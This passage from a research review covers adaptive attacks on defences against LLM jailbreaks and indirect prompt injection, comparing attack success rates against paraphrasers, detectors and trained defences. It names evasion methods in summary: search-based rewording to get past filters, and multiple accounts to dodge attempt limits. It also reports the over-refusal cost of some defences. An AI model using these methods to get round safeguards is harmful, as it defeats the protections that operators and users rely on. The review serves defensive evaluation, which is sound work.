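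*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker with full access to two agents and to each of eight defences, including a paraphraser that reworded outside documents. In 100 test cases, adversarial strings made without accounting for the paraphraser had an ASR of 53% on an agent based on Vicuna-7B and 8% on one based on Llama 3 8B. Strings designed to account for it raised these rates to 79% and 54%.

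The lower rates are close to the 56% and 9% that the hidden instructions achieved with no string and no defence. Paraphrasing therefore cancelled the effect of the ordinary strings, as it did for Vicuna in the original jailbreak experiment, but the adaptive attacker more than restored it. The adaptive attacker's rates are worst-case figures, because few attackers would have the paraphraser's parameters. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test combinations of defences or measure the effect on ordinary tasks.

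Paraphrasing has the same weakness in systems that search a collection of documents before answering. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that rewording the user's query made planted documents only slightly less effective, and that attackers who anticipated the rewording regained all of the lost effectiveness.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

The best-known evidence about adaptive attackers is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have an ASR close to zero.

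They counted an attack as adaptive if the attacker changed the method to counter the particular defence and had plenty of computing power. They used four general approaches: following gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes changes, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the approach that seemed most likely to work. They also checked the apparently successful attacks by hand, in case the automatic scoring was wrong.

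| Type of defence | Defences | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions or markers | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | ASR above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | ASR of 96–100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | ASR above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; ASR of 95% for MELON |

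Some of these defences had looked excellent in static tests. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% with a fixed set of attacks and 96% with the adaptive search.

None of the twelve defences rewrites the user's prompt and has the target model answer or judge the rewrite. MELON comes closest. It runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the outside data, then checks whether the agent takes any of the same actions. AttriGuard makes a similar comparison but rewrites the outside data instead. The table therefore gives no ASR for paraphrase, simplification or backtranslation, which may do better or worse than these twelve. Its figures do show that a near-zero ASR in a static test is weak evidence of robustness, and this applies to every defence in this report that has faced only static attacks.

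The MELON experiment also gives a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. The search reached an ASR of 76% with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it, so most attacks succeeded even when the design was secret.

### Adaptive tests of rewriting defences

Few rewriting defences have been tested against attackers who know the prompt will be rewritten. Wang, Wan and Wang tested SRD-GUARD only with static attacks, and in their threat model the attacker has no access to the safety mechanisms.

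*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes another defence that works on the prompt's text, distinguishes attackers who don't know that a defence exists, those who know that one exists but not its exact rule, and those who know the rule and can search for attacks against the whole system. The experiments cover only the first group, and the paper claims no robustness against the third.

Three defences from earlier sections did face adaptive attacks. PAIR had an ASR of 36% against SemanticSmooth on Vicuna, while the ASR was 15% for Soft Instruction Control and 7–10% for AttriGuard. The last two protect agents against prompt injection, where the system can assume that it shouldn't follow instructions in outside documents. A jailbreak defence can't assume that about the user's message, so it may not do as well.

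The results vary too much to support a single estimate of how well rewriting works, but they suggest that simple paraphrase is the weakest form and that checks based on an answer or an action hold up better. Simplification is the least certain, because RePD is the only simplification defence that has faced attackers who knew its design. An attacker who learned that a system strips out roles and stories would have reason to ask an ordinary-looking question instead, which a simplifier can't expose.

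### What a fair test needs

**Access to the whole system.** An attack that targets only one stage of a defence can succeed less often than the original jailbreaks, as happened in *GuardrailAgent* (2026). One stage of this defence compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks. The researchers reworded each of 1,440 jailbreaks until it no longer resembled the stored ones, for up to 20 rounds. Of these, 232 got past the comparison, 48 also got past the next stage, and 20 (1.4%) produced a harmful answer. The original jailbreaks had succeeded 4.9% of the time.

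The "adaptive" attack was therefore weaker than the one it replaced, probably because the rewording that hid the prompts from one stage also made them less effective as jailbreaks. In a fair test, the attacker would choose each change by its effect on the final answer.

The parts around a rewriter also need testing. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a version of their defence that paraphrased and marked only the prompts that a classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Rewriting only suspicious prompts, which the previous section mentioned as a way to protect answer quality, gives no protection against harmful prompts that the detector misses. An attacker may also find the detector easier to defeat than the rewriter.

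An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the report states how many attempts the attacker had. PAIR had 60 prompts per request in one experiment, the attacker in another had ten attempts, and the attacker tested against AttriGuard had 200. Ideally, a report would also show how the ASR rises with each attempt, for both the defended and undefended systems.

On a selected set of cases, the automated search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. The researchers recommend telling human testers about any defences in place. They also advise designers to spend time attacking their own defence and to make it easy for others to do so.

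**Over-refusal alongside ASR.** On Llama, Self-Reminder had a much lower ASR than spotlighting against the adaptive attacker, but it also refused 22.8% of the safe prompts, compared with 13.6% for spotlighting. ASR alone doesn't show this trade-off. With rewriting, a stricter scorer or a harsher simplification can also lower the ASR by refusing more legitimate users.

A basic adaptive test doesn't take much computing power. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics processor, and about 165 hours for all eight combinations of model and defence. Rerunning part of the test with different random choices gave the same totals, although about a quarter of the individual outcomes changed.

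### What a higher cost buys

A rewriter that an adaptive attacker can eventually get past may still be useful because it makes attacks take more time and computation. Jain and colleagues hold this view. Nasr and colleagues also accept defences that rely on computational difficulty, as cryptography does, but not ones that a group of ordinary graphics processors can overcome in a day.

The disagreement is partly about which attackers matter. Rewriting can stop many jailbreaks copied from websites, and someone who copies one may give up after two refusals. Even Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. A determined attacker can automate the attempts, so five times as much work may only mean a longer wait.

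Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If rewriting lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 2%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 65% to 18%. In 100 attempts, it falls only from nearly 100% to 87%. Rewriting therefore helps much more if something else limits the number of attempts.

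The formula somewhat overestimates the attacker's success over repeated attempts, because some requests are harder than others. With a 9.7% chance of success per attempt, it predicts that the layered defence on Qwen would fail for 64% of requests within ten attempts. The measured figure was lower but still high, at 45%.

The attacker may have to search again for a working prompt on each new system. Only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also worked when Bayoumi and colleagues tried them once on Llama with the same defence. But everyone on a public service uses the same system, so one person can find a prompt that works and share it, at least until the company finds and blocks it.

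Extra attempts also give the company more chances to notice an attack. A service could group similar prompts and restrict an account that keeps sending variations of a refused request. But *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) found weaknesses in how such defences group prompts, and the researchers think capable attackers would probably find them on their own. They tested their own version of the defence, not a deployed one, and say their results suggest ways to improve it. As with divided requests, an attacker could also get round a limit on attempts by using several accounts that the service can't connect.
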